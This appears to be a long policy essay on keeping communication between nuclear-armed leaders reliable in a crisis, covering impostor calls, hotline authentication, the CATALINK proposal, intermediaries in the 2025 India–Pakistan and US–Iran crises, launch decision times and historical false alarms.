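A line that survives is of little use if the leader doubts who is on it. In 2020 Russian pranksters telephoned the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, and one of them pretended to be António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) lists this call among deepfakes (AI-faked sound or video), but an ordinary impression seems to have been enough. The pranksters got through to Duda again in November 2022, hours after a missile killed two people in a Polish village near Ukraine. This time Duda thought he was talking to President Emmanuel Macron of France about the explosion and the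 danger of war with Russia.

In June 2022 several European mayors held video calls with a man they took for Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Steins treats this as a case of AI impersonation, although German journalists later concluded that the callers had re-edited footage of a real interview. These hoaxes are better evidence of careless staff than of what AI can do. But software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so a caller no longer needs to be a good mimic or have suitable old footage.

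False warnings to the public can also frighten the people who hear them and mislead foreign governments. On 3 November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Residents Horrified as Hackers Seize Control of Emergency Alert System* that unknown hackers had broadcast warnings of an imminent nuclear attack to Russians and Ukrainians. Analysts abroad who see a country sending its people to shelters may conclude that its leaders expect retaliation for something they are about to do. Experts cited in King's College London's *New study analyses impact of emerging technology on nuclear safety* also feared that deepfakes in classified data could make leaders doubt their own intelligence services.

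Cryptography can stop most impostors, although secrecy alone is not enough. The random tapes on the first hotline hid the text $m$ by transmitting $c = m \oplus k$. An intruder who controlled the cable and knew the exact wording could have made the receiver read $m'$ instead, without ever seeing the tape $k$, by sending

$$c' = c \oplus m \oplus m', \qquad \text{since} \qquad c' \oplus k = m'$$

He could hardly have predicted a leader's letter, but a familiar test message would have been easier to predict. Modern systems prevent forgery by attaching a tag, a short number that the sender's machine computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver's machine repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. With a 128-bit tag, a forger without the key has almost no chance of guessing right. The sender must also number or date each message, or an intruder could record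 a genuine "we have stopped firing" and send it again two days later.

A valid authentication tag proves that someone with the key sent the message and that nobody has changed it, but not that the sender is the head of government or still controls the missiles. In August 1991, plotters in Moscow cut off Mikhail Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday house in Crimea, and President George H. W. Bush could not reach him until 21 August. If the plotters had sent Washington a hotline message in Gorbachev's name, the equipment would have correctly shown that it came from Moscow.

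Authentication also does not make a sender honest. The earlier likelihood ratio of about 0.95 for a bare denial is for a message already assumed to be genuine, so even perfect authentication would not make the denial more convincing.

### CATALINK

Much of the recent work on these problems comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that published Steins's report in 2025. In *Lost Signals*, which the institute published in November, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust their hotlines and makes political and technical recommendations. The institute also promotes its own remedy, a proposed text-message system called CATALINK, so it has an interest in showing that existing lines are inadequate.

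Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, presented the original idea in 2019. Each leader would have a small, very simple computer called a Puck, with a keyboard and a screen. The leader or an aide types a message, and the Puck encrypts it. A second device, the Broker, picks a working route, which could be the ordinary internet, a satellite or a special radio network. The receiving Puck sends back a receipt only after it has decrypted the message.

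The designers want rival governments to be able to trust the system without trusting each other or the Americans who thought of it. They publish the design so that anyone can inspect it, and each government would build its own Pucks from parts it trusts. The 2020 design uses an open processor standard, one gigabyte of memory, and an operating-system core called seL4. The developers of seL4 have proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires. The proof rules out many of the programming errors that hackers exploit, but it does not cover faulty chips or careless users.

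Officials would hand over the secret keys in person before any crisis. No company or foreign agency would then have to vouch for anyone's identity, and each sender could choose its own cipher. This takes a lot of diplomacy, because nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs and each pair needs its own keys to talk privately. American and North Korean officials would have to meet, as would Indian and Pakistani ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* accepts that some states may join before others and that some may use the system only for talks between two governments.

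The Nautilus Institute estimated that it would take about ten minutes to start a Puck, write and send a message, and have the other side decrypt and read it, including a first translation. That is the best case, with the recipient already waiting. It would use up all the decision time after a launch from a nearby submarine, but it would be quick enough for arranging a ceasefire over several hours.

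Accounts of the project's progress differ widely. The European Leadership Network says that the project has gone beyond the conceptual stage and is ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. The GitHub user n2vi, who hosts the project's code, describes it in *hotline* as a proof of concept that has exchanged a few messages and is "still a long way from a product". Governments could evaluate the current design, but nobody appears to have built a system that a leader could use. In 2020 its designers estimated that a prototype Puck would cost $10–12 million and two years' work on the radio network another $18–22 million. The total is well under the price of one modern fighter aircraft, but it excludes the cost of running the network for decades.

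Money is probably a smaller obstacle than political support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) says the system needs the support of most nuclear-armed states. Its named backers are the foreign ministries of Switzerland and Germany, and neither country has nuclear weapons of its own. Publishing the design may remove the fear of a hidden American back door, but it does not give any government a reason to want to communicate over the system.

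### Radio networks with no centre

CATALINK's last resort is a mesh network, in which each radio passes messages to its neighbours until they reach the recipient. It has no central exchange for an enemy to destroy, and if one radio fails, messages can take another path. The Nautilus Institute says a wireless mesh was the only network available in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and another helped rescuers at the World Trade Center site in 2001. But those networks covered a single city or a few streets, where radios could be placed close together.

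Crossing an ocean is much harder. Two radios that need a clear path between them can be at most about

$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

kilometres apart, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their heights in metres. For antennas 30 metres above the sea, the limit is about 45 kilometres, so a single chain of ships across 5,000 kilometres of ocean would need more than a hundred of them, with no spares. Balloons 20 kilometres up could be more than 1,100 kilometres apart, and about five hops would do. Balloons are easier to lose, however, and Google's parent company closed Loon, the balloon project that the 2020 design mentioned, the following year.

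The designers still prefer a network at sea because they expect ships to survive an attack better than ground stations and to face fewer regulations than aircraft. Longer radio waves can travel beyond the horizon. Nuclear explosions disrupt very low frequencies less, but these frequencies carry little data and need huge transmitting antennas that an enemy can easily find.

The network would carry a constant stream of encrypted traffic. Regular use would reveal faults, and eavesdroppers would be unable to tell when leaders were really talking. The plan called for a trial with 100 radios and then a worldwide test with 1,000. Neither appears to have taken place.

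Steins warns that such a network would be expensive and that rivals might see it as preparation for war. Their suspicion would be reasonable, because a network that can carry ceasefire offers throughout a nuclear war could also carry launch orders. The 2020 report suggested that governments might later use the technology inside their own nuclear command systems. The institute now says that CATALINK should stay separate from those systems. This is the better choice, because an enemy has much less reason to attack a network that is useful only for communication between the two sides.

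### Messages agreed in advance

A damaged network can still carry short messages. At 50 bits a second, about the speed of the first hotline's teleprinters, a long letter takes most of an hour. If both capitals hold a book of numbered sentences, already translated, the sender only has to transmit a sentence number, a time and place, and an authentication tag. These total about 200 bits and take four seconds to send. Steins gives "No launch detected" as an example of such a sentence. Others might be "We will not strike capitals" or "Our forces stop firing at the stated time".

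This method works well for the simple, conspicuous limits that Schelling had in mind, but not for complicated bargains. "Our forces stop firing" may or may not cover a militia, a blockade or a cyber attack. The two governments would have to settle such questions before a war, when neither wants to discuss how it might lose or stop one. An officer can also send the wrong number, so the system should show him the full sentence before he sends it, and the receiver should be able to ask for it again.

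The Nautilus Institute also proposes distress codes to warn that someone may have compromised the system. A leader could use a similar code to tell the other side that he is writing under threat. But the people threatening him may be his own generals, who might know the code, and he may not want an enemy to learn that he has lost control of his nuclear forces. Putting a few hundred sentences in a book would cost almost nothing, and any two governments with a working line could do it without CATALINK, although the negotiations would be hard.

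### Fingerprints and voices

Steins recommends adding biometric checks, which identify people by physical traits. He rates iris scans highest for security, and fingerprints slightly lower but easier for different countries to adopt. He rates voice recognition worst for risk of misuse, which makes sense because software can now clone voices. He expects governments to object on privacy grounds, and rivals' equipment may be incompatible.

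Biometric checks would protect less than they seem to. If the sender's own government built the Puck that performs the scan, the receiver learns only that the Puck reports a match, and a dishonest government could build one that always does. The receiver could check the scan itself if it had a copy of the leader's fingerprint or iris pattern, but few leaders would give that to an adversary, and none could change it after a theft. A scan would help a government keep impostors and rebellious officers away from its own terminal, but the password and physical security key used in the 2020 design provide much of the same protection.

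Biometric checks are also unreliable in wartime. A leader may be burned, bandaged or dead, and his successor may never have registered a fingerprint. A coup plotter could press a captured leader's finger to a scanner. An agreed list of successors, with keys that each can use, would probably work better. The list would have to give names or offices but not locations, since an enemy could use it to choose targets. The CATALINK project intends to restrict its system to heads of government and their official successors.

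### Promises to leave the line alone

The simplest protection would be an agreement not to attack the line. A 2021 King's College London report, summarised in APLN's *Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Stability* (2021), suggested that nuclear-armed states promise not to target each other's nuclear command and control. Two agreements offer limited precedents. The American–Soviet agreement of September 1971 on nuclear accidents requires each side to tell the other at once about signs of interference with its warning systems or related communications, if the interference could lead to nuclear war. New START prohibited interference with the satellites that each side used to check compliance, but that protection ended with the treaty in February 2026.

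A broad promise not to attack communications would be hard to keep. Armies attack them because doing so helps win battles, and the same satellites and cables often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Each side might also route ordinary military traffic through the protected systems to keep it safe. Cyber attacks complicate the promise further because a hidden program that is only spying can look exactly like one waiting to shut the system down. Bracken stops short of proposing a ban and notes that some strategists think announcing restraint conveys weakness.

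A promise not to attack the hotline would have a better chance if it covered only the terminals, ground stations and dedicated circuits, since an enemy would gain little by silencing the traffic they carry. Each government could also act alone by adding these sites to its list of places that commanders may not attack without the leader's approval. It would not need inspectors, and it would have a selfish reason to comply, because getting the enemy to stop firing requires someone on the other side who can receive a ceasefire offer and order forces to stop.

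## Passing messages through a third country

A third-country channel carries messages through a government trusted by both sides, or by one side and its ally. Governments use one when they have no direct line or war has destroyed it. They may also need one when the line works but answering it would look weak, or when the adversary will believe a fact only if somebody else confirms it. In May 2025 India and Pakistan had a working telephone line between their heads of military operations, yet the American secretary of state talked to both governments before the two officers agreed on a ceasefire.

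### Courier, mediator, witness

A third country acting only as a courier delivers the sender's words unchanged, and both governments can deny in public that they are talking. But each handover takes time, and a leak can force a leader to reject an offer he might have accepted in private. A courier also can't help when each government is waiting for the other to ask for a truce.

A mediator can solve that problem by proposing terms that neither side wants to propose itself. He can also add rewards or threats of his own. But he usually wants an agreement, so he is tempted to make each side sound more willing than it is, and the two sides may end up agreeing to different things. He may also favour one side, or leak a concession to gain credit.

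A third country acting as a witness vouches for a fact, ideally using its own satellites or radars. Soviet ships could do this in June 1967, when Egypt accused American carriers of taking part in Israel's air strikes. A witness needs time to check, and it may share only its conclusion to hide how good its satellites are. It may also slant its account to help a friendly country.

How much a witness is worth depends on his independence. In the earlier invented example, the receiver puts the chance that a missile was a deliberate attack at 20 per cent. Suppose that an attacker would be preparing more launches, that after an accident there would be none, and that a witness reports seeing none. Let $e$ be the chance that his sensors mislead him and $b$ the chance that he is only repeating what the accused government told him. The likelihood ratio is

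$$L = \frac{b+(1-b)\,e}{b+(1-b)(1-e)}$$

If $e$ is 5 per cent and the witness is fully independent, $L$ is about 0.05 and the receiver's estimate falls to 1 per cent. If the receiver thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the witness is repeating a denial, $L$ is 0.35 and the estimate falls only to 8 per cent. The best witness is therefore often an ally of the receiver, as Moscow was of Egypt.

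### The ceasefire of 10 May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on 7 May. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs the next four days in *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025). He wrote it within weeks, using press reports and official statements, and calls it tentative.

Pakistan publicly denied sending drones into India on the first two nights, so many Pakistanis saw India's retaliation as fresh aggression. At about 1:45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that came down in India's own Punjab. Clary finds no evidence of this and suggests that Pakistan either wanted a pretext for its own missile attack or had misread signs of a real Indian attack. About 45 minutes later, India hit an air base near Rawalpindi. A third country with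 satellites might have been able to check the spokesman's claim, but probably not in 45 minutes.

Before the fighting, Pakistan appointed its intelligence chief as national security adviser to revive a dormant channel to his Indian counterpart. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said on 8 May that the two advisers were in contact, but the army then said they had not spoken directly. Nukta reported that American officials concluded direct communication had broken down. Vice President JD Vance called the war "fundamentally none of our business" on 8 May. The next day, after new intelligence alarmed Washington, he phoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and suggested a plan he thought Pakistan might accept. Modi listened but did not commit, according to Indian foreign ministry sources cited by Egypt Independent.

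Clary's account gives these times for 10 May, here converted to Indian time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 | News breaks that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees its nuclear weapons |
| By 8:30 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 9:15 | Pakistan's head of military operations rings his Indian counterpart, Rajiv Ghai, who does not come to the phone |
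| 11:00 | Pakistan's defence minister says no nuclear meeting is scheduled, and India repeats that it will not escalate if Pakistan does not |
| By 11:30 | Rubio has spoken to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar |
| After 12:00 | Pakistan's mission in New Delhi repeats the request for a call |
| 13:15 | The two officers speak briefly |
| 15:30 | They speak again and agree on a ceasefire |
| 17:25 | President Trump announces it |
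| About 18:00 | India announces it |

Rubio told each side that the other was ready to stop, so neither government had to ask for a truce. Dar told Shah, Shahzad and colleagues at Reuters that he had replied that Pakistan would stop if India did. According to an Indian official, Rubio took the same conditional offer from Pakistan to Jaishankar. Rubio exaggerated only slightly, since India had said from the start that it would respond only to further attacks. He also offered Munir American help in starting talks, which Pakistan valued because India has insisted since 1972 on settling their disputes without outsiders.

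Jaishankar reportedly replied that any proposal had to come over the military line, so Pakistan's officer had to keep calling. India says Ghai was in meetings at 9:15. Clary thinks the government was more likely still deciding what he should say. An Indian journalist close to the government reports a brief conversation at 10:38 about Pakistan's fear of an imminent attack on the port of Karachi. The official timeline omits this conversation, and Clary suggests that a more junior Indian officer took the call or that the report is wrong.

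Little is public about what the officers said. According to India's announcement, they agreed at 3:30 p.m. to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m. They spoke again two days later. So Rubio established that both governments would stop, and the officers settled when they would stop and which forces were covered, the details most likely to be distorted when a message is passed on.

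Rubio also announced that the two countries would begin talks "on a broad set of issues at a neutral site", which India quickly denied. Clary calls the United States an "imperfect telephone". India might, for instance, have agreed to discuss terrorism and Pakistani-held Kashmir, and American diplomats might have described that agreement in the terms Pakistan would like most. The denial did not break the ceasefire, probably because the two officers had agreed on its terms directly.

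China's foreign minister telephoned both governments, and Iranian and Saudi ministers visited both. Clary says nobody outside knows whether they carried anything important.

Pakistan's talk of a nuclear meeting may have been a message to Washington. The analyst Michael Kugelman told Reuters that it might have been "an indirect call for external mediation", while Dar said the alarm was overblown. Clary notes that in some earlier crises Pakistan seems to have changed its nuclear readiness partly so that Americans would see it. A drawback of mediation is that if outsiders step in only when they fear nuclear war, the weaker side has a reason to frighten them. Washington could reduce that incentive by stepping in sooner.

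### Who stopped the fighting?

Trump said the United States had mediated the ceasefire. According to *Modi to Trump* (Kapoor, 2025), Modi told him in June that the Indian and Pakistani militaries had arranged it directly. Analysts cited by CNN (2025) say that India resists mediation because it sees itself as a regional power, while Pakistan tends to welcome it. An Indian account in Firstpost says that Pakistan begged Washington to intervene and that Washington told it to use the military hotline.

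These accounts are more compatible than the politicians' statements suggest. An analysis in The Wire concludes that the officers worked out the mechanics without a mediator, but that they were talking because Washington had pushed both governments. This fits the timeline well, although it is unclear whether Rubio reached Jaishankar before or after Pakistan's first call at 9:15. The fighting might have ended without Rubio, since Pakistan had hit back and may have felt it had made its point, and India had a standing offer to stop. But that would probably have taken longer and risked another night of missiles.

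Trump announced the truce about half an hour before India did and later said he had used trade as an inducement, which India denies. In the next crisis, Indian leaders may hesitate to take an American call if they expect him to describe it in public.

### A fax machine in Tehran

Switzerland's role between the United States and Iran is closer to that of a courier. The two countries broke off relations in 1980, and Switzerland has since represented American interests in Iran as the protecting power. Iran has no nuclear weapons and had none in 2020, so the Swiss case is evidence about carrying messages but not about nuclear decisions.

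On 3 January 2020, an American strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general. Within hours, Washington sent an encrypted fax to the Swiss embassy in Tehran urging Iran not to escalate, according to *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis* (Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon, 2020). The fax machine was in a sealed room and used a secure Swiss network that linked the embassy to Bern and Washington. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, delivered the message by hand to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif. Zarif reacted angrily and called the American secretary of state a bully, but two days later he gave Leitner a more restrained answer. On a direct telephone call, the Americans would have heard the outburst and might have responded angrily too.

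On 8 January Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It then sent a fax through the Swiss saying that its retaliation was over, according to Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*. Trump answered with sanctions. The missiles had killed nobody, though more than 100 soldiers had brain injuries, and both leaders could stop without much humiliation. The fax meant Washington need not brace for a second wave, but Iranian air defence crews were still waiting for an American counter-attack. A few hours after the missile strike, one of them shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

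The International Crisis Group argued for a direct US–Iran hotline because the two countries had come close to war three times between June 2019 and January 2020 without an effective channel. The Swiss route existed throughout that period and could carry carefully written letters between the capitals, but a naval captain in the Gulf could hardly use it to ask about an approaching speedboat.

### Go-betweens under fire

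The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran had no nuclear weapons, only highly enriched uranium that could be a step towards them, but the war shows how intermediaries fare when one of the capitals they serve is being bombed.

The Swiss channel continued to operate after the ambassador and his last five Swiss colleagues left Iran by road on 11 March. The Swiss foreign ministry, the FDFA (2026), said it could carry out its mandate from anywhere and would keep the channel open. Without an embassy in Tehran, nobody could hand a letter to a minister, and the FDFA has not said how it delivered messages instead. A small team returned to Tehran in April.

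Mediators had trouble finding someone in Iran to talk to. In March, foreign ministers from four countries met in Riyadh to look for a way to end the war, but Israel had just killed Ali Larijani, the Iranian security chief they had hoped to deal with. Egyptian intelligence then opened a channel to the Revolutionary Guards, the powerful force that protects the regime, and proposed a five-day pause, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Political Wire (2026). Oman and Qatar, the usual mediators, had come under Iranian fire, and Qatar refused to mediate while the attacks continued.

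Pakistan then took over as intermediary. Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues (2026) report in *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal* that its team relayed messages over a secure system and warned staff that a leak could mean life in prison. Munir could reach Trump directly. In early April the two sides agreed on a truce. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced it as a ceasefire "everywhere including Lebanon", where Israel was fighting the Iranian-backed group Hezbollah. Vance said the next day that the United States had never agreed to include Lebanon. Reuters (2026) reported that he called it a "legitimate misunderstanding" on Iran's part. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan overstated what the United States had accepted or the United States changed its mind.

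In May American negotiators began to doubt that their Iranian counterparts spoke for the Guards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes how they checked. Around 10 May Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, called Nechirvan Barzani, the president of Iraq's Kurdistan region, whom both sides trusted. Barzani insisted on speaking directly to the Guards' commander, Ahmad Vahidi. On 14 May a Guards official brought an encrypted phone to Barzani's office, and Vahidi said that he fully supported the negotiators. Getting this answer took about four days, and Barzani could confirm only that Vahidi had said it, not that he meant it.

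Qatar returned as a mediator in mid-May. On 11 June its negotiators were stuck on the runway in Tehran while Iran and the United States exchanged strikes. Trump had threatened to hit Iran very hard that night, but he called the strikes off after the emir of Qatar telephoned to say that a deal was close. Three days later Israel bombed Beirut, and the Qataris talked Iran out of retaliating. Both interventions required more than relaying messages. The two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June, but it soon collapsed.

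By August some regional sources thought the Pakistanis were giving overly optimistic accounts of the talks to create momentum. In December Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials because he wanted both countries to give Iran the same message. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that no direct talks are planned, mainly because Iran insists on preconditions. According to Xinhua, Qatar usually talks to Iran's foreign minister, the speaker of parliament and the secretary of its security council, while the Emirates have built a channel to Vahidi. Using two channels reaches more of a divided government, but if the wording differs, Iranians who compare the messages will not know which version is the offer.

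### What to settle in peacetime

Philippe Welti, a former Swiss ambassador to Iran, argues in *Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran* (2026) that only a widely trusted country with an independent foreign policy can pass messages between adversaries. He doubts that Pakistan qualifies, since it bombed Iranian territory in 2024. But he is hardly impartial about Switzerland, and Pakistan's army chief could reach Trump by telephone. Neutrality matters most in a courier, while a mediator also needs influence. A government would do well to arrange for both and tell the adversary which of them carries formal offers. It should also review the choice periodically. Sweden, for example, represents American interests in North Korea, but it joined NATO in 2024 and might be less welcome in Pyongyang during a war.

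Each side should name the officials who will receive messages, with several deputies in case the first is dead or in hiding. At least one should be able to speak for the people who control the weapons. The intermediary needs its own list of officials, its own encrypted network and a way to work from outside both capitals. Few people should see the messages. Keeping them in a locked room and giving keys to only a few people can ensure this without threats of life imprisonment.

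The message should be written in the sender's own language and numbered, and it should give the time of writing and the time any offer lapses. The intermediary can add a translation and comments, but on a separate page. A ceasefire offer should list the places, forces and allies it covers. A line saying whether Lebanon was covered would have exposed the disagreement before Sharif announced the truce, but it might also have prevented the truce. Negotiators may therefore sometimes choose to leave such a point open, but both sides should know that it is open. They should also agree on who announces the result and in what words.

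A receipt from the intermediary shows only that he has the message. The sender also needs a receipt showing when the named official got it. For an important offer, that official should also say in his own words what he thinks the sender is proposing, and the sender should confirm or correct it. Two governments arranging a ceasefire usually have time for this extra round trip, but a leader with a missile warning does not. Harmless test questions, like those suggested for a direct line, would show how many hours the route takes.

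## Lengthening the time before a launch decision

How much time a missile warning leaves a leader depends on where the missile was launched and how fast his own staff work.

### From launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), by Bruce Blair, a scholar and former American missile launch officer, gives a detailed timetable for the American response to a launch of land-based missiles from Russia. The last column below applies the same steps to a missile launched from a submarine close to shore. The figures in that column are rough estimates, not Blair's, and assume a ten-minute flight, a president who answers immediately and a briefing of one or two sentences.

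| Step | Land-based missile (minutes after launch) | Submarine close to shore (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| An infrared satellite sees the missile's exhaust | 1 | 1 |
| Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | 4 | 4 |
| Staff connect the president and any advisers they can reach | 4–9 | 4 |
| The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and his options | 9–10 | 4 |
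| Ground radars confirm the attack | 10–15 | 3–5 |
| The president deliberates | 10–17 | 4–5 |
| He gives an order and proves his identity with a code | 17–17.5 | 5–5.5 |
| The Pentagon's war room sends the order | 18–20 | 6–8 |
| Missile crews check the order and send launch signals | 20–22 | 8–10 |
| American land-based missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | From 10 |
| The first enemy warheads explode | 27–30 | 10 |

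Blair's timetable gives the president about seven minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives him two or three at best, while *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives him less than ten. The estimates probably differ mainly in how long they allow for assessment. Advisers may not be much help in that time. Blair writes that they sometimes fail to join the call in time, in both exercises and real alarms, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

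In the submarine case, the president has about one minute to decide. Five minutes pass between his order and the first American launch, so he must decide by minute 5. The American silos are far inland and would probably survive a little longer than Washington, so a missile from a nearby submarine mainly threatens the president and his communications. A 1980 U.S. Senate report describes one way to save time at the start. Satellites and coastal radars sent their data straight to four command posts, which could all assess it at the same time.

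Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, faced a situation close to the submarine case on 3 October 1979. The Pentagon telephoned him at 4 a.m. because a radar in Oregon had reported with high confidence a missile launched from a submarine. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom reported that the duty officer had considered bringing in the defence secretary. But no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The Oregon radar had mistaken an object from space for a missile.

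Blair's timetable doesn't include a call to Moscow and leaves little time for one. Hotline operators need the president's approval, so they could not send a question until he was on the line, some time between minutes 4 and 9. The estimate for CATALINK is ten minutes a message, so a question and an answer would take twenty, and the president has to decide by minute 17. A prepared reply might arrive sooner, but he would learn almost nothing from a bare denial. After a launch from a nearby submarine, even a prepared reply would arrive too late.

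### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. The warning appeared at the Pentagon, the bomber headquarters and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian warning command. Wright (2015) says in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it didn't look like a local fault.

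Software for simulating an attack had got from a test into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that NORAD never managed to reproduce the failure. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data ran for three minutes, and after eight minutes NORAD was confident that there was no attack. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that bomber crews had boarded their planes. Officers ended the alarm because the satellites and radars themselves showed no attack.

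A 46-cent computer chip apparently caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD's computer constantly sent routine messages listing "000" missiles launched, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The sensors again showed nothing unusual, and this alarm too lasted only minutes. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after officers had already judged the warning false. NORAD left the computer running to find the fault, and the false warning came back on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that some bomber crews started their engines again.

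On one of these two nights Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report an attack by 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits the reported number better, since a chip that turned zeros into twos could easily produce 2,200.

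American officers do not appear to have used a direct line in either alarm, although a secret protocol for urgent nuclear messages between Washington and Moscow had been in force since March 1977. They had little reason to ask Moscow anything, because they got the answer from their own sensors within minutes. But they could have told Moscow why American aircraft were suddenly taking off. Five days after the November alarm, Brezhnev complained through his ambassador that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States took almost three weeks to reply and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official said he hoped that the Soviets had similar safeguards.

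On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and he distrusted the satellites. According to Physics Today, ground radars would have detected real missiles minutes later, and they showed nothing. Petrov recalled that he was sure only after about 23 minutes. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the satellite had mistaken sunlight on cloud tops for missile launches. Petrov's doubt kept the warning from going further until the radars could check it, and Moscow did not use the hotline.

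The alarm of 25 January 1995 began with a real rocket, a Norwegian one that scientists had launched to study the Northern Lights. Advance notice of the launch never reached the Russian radar crews. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) describes how the rocket looked like the first phase of an attack and how President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear command system. The flight lasted about 24 minutes. By most accounts, Russian officers saw within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia, so the alarm ended once they had had time to track its path. There is no sign that Yeltsin used the hotline to ask Washington about it.

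Every false alarm so far has ended without a launch, as supporters of the present American system can fairly point out, but four cases are too few to give a good estimate of the odds. If each alarm had carried a one-in-ten chance of war, all four would still have ended safely about 66 per cent of the time. None of the four came during a shooting war, when officers would have been more inclined to believe their screens.

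### How much to believe an alarm

Consider an invented sensor that reports 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of cases when there is no attack. Suppose that before the alarm, on a quiet day, the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. After the alarm it is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.09$$

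Because attacks are so rare, about ten out of eleven alarms from this excellent sensor are false. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100 before any alarm, the same alarm is much more likely to be real.

| What the sensors report | Quiet day (1 in 10,000) | Crisis (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 9% | 91% |
| One gives an alarm, and a second, independent sensor of the same quality sees nothing | 0.1% | 9% |
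| Both give an alarm | 99% | 99.99% |

If a second sensor detects nothing, the crisis figure falls from 91 per cent to 9. No message from the adversary is likely to lower it as much within minutes. But this applies only if the second sensor could have detected the missiles. If the horizon still blocks a radar's view, or an enemy has jammed it, its failure to detect missiles is not evidence that there are none.

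The sensors must also be independent. Suppose that in one out of 10,000 cases without an attack, a shared fault makes both sensors report one. The chance of an attack after two alarms on a quiet day then falls from 99 per cent to about 49 per cent. The 1979 fault was in the computers that displayed the sensors' data, so it could have made any number of sensors seem to agree. Officers discovered the mistake because they could still check what each sensor was reporting.

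### Ways to gain time

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the United States already requires at least two independent sensor systems, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, to detect a threat before its system raises an alert. This rule makes a mistake less likely. In Blair's timetable, though, staff may reach the president before the radars can detect anything, so waiting for confirmation could use up most of the seven minutes he has to decide.

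Advance notice of missile tests saves some of that time. In March 1980, American officers held an emergency conference because the possible path of a Soviet test missile included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported on the episode, which ended after five minutes, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. Under the 1988 agreement on launch notifications, the officers would have known the planned impact area a day beforehand.

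In 2018, Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, carried it out. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) recommends making forces and command posts harder to destroy, so that a president who waits loses less. For example, the United States can send more submarines to sea and move its bombers. It could also build mobile land-based missiles, an option the Obama administration considered and rejected.

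They also want the president's advisers to practise the procedure, because senior officials join exercises so rarely that some would be learning it during an attack. Rehearsal would keep the president from having to spend the few minutes of a missile's flight on explanations.

A government can also give up launch on warning. The United States adopted launch on warning as an option in 1979 for fear that a Soviet strike would destroy its missiles in their silos, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023). A 1968 Strategic Air Command history in the National Security Archive (2019) collection had already called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarines. Successive administrations have said that they do not rely on the option. Falcone and colleagues argue that just having it puts pressure on a president, because letting the time run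 out becomes a decision too. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that others see nothing inherently dangerous in an option to launch quickly, since the president can already choose to wait.

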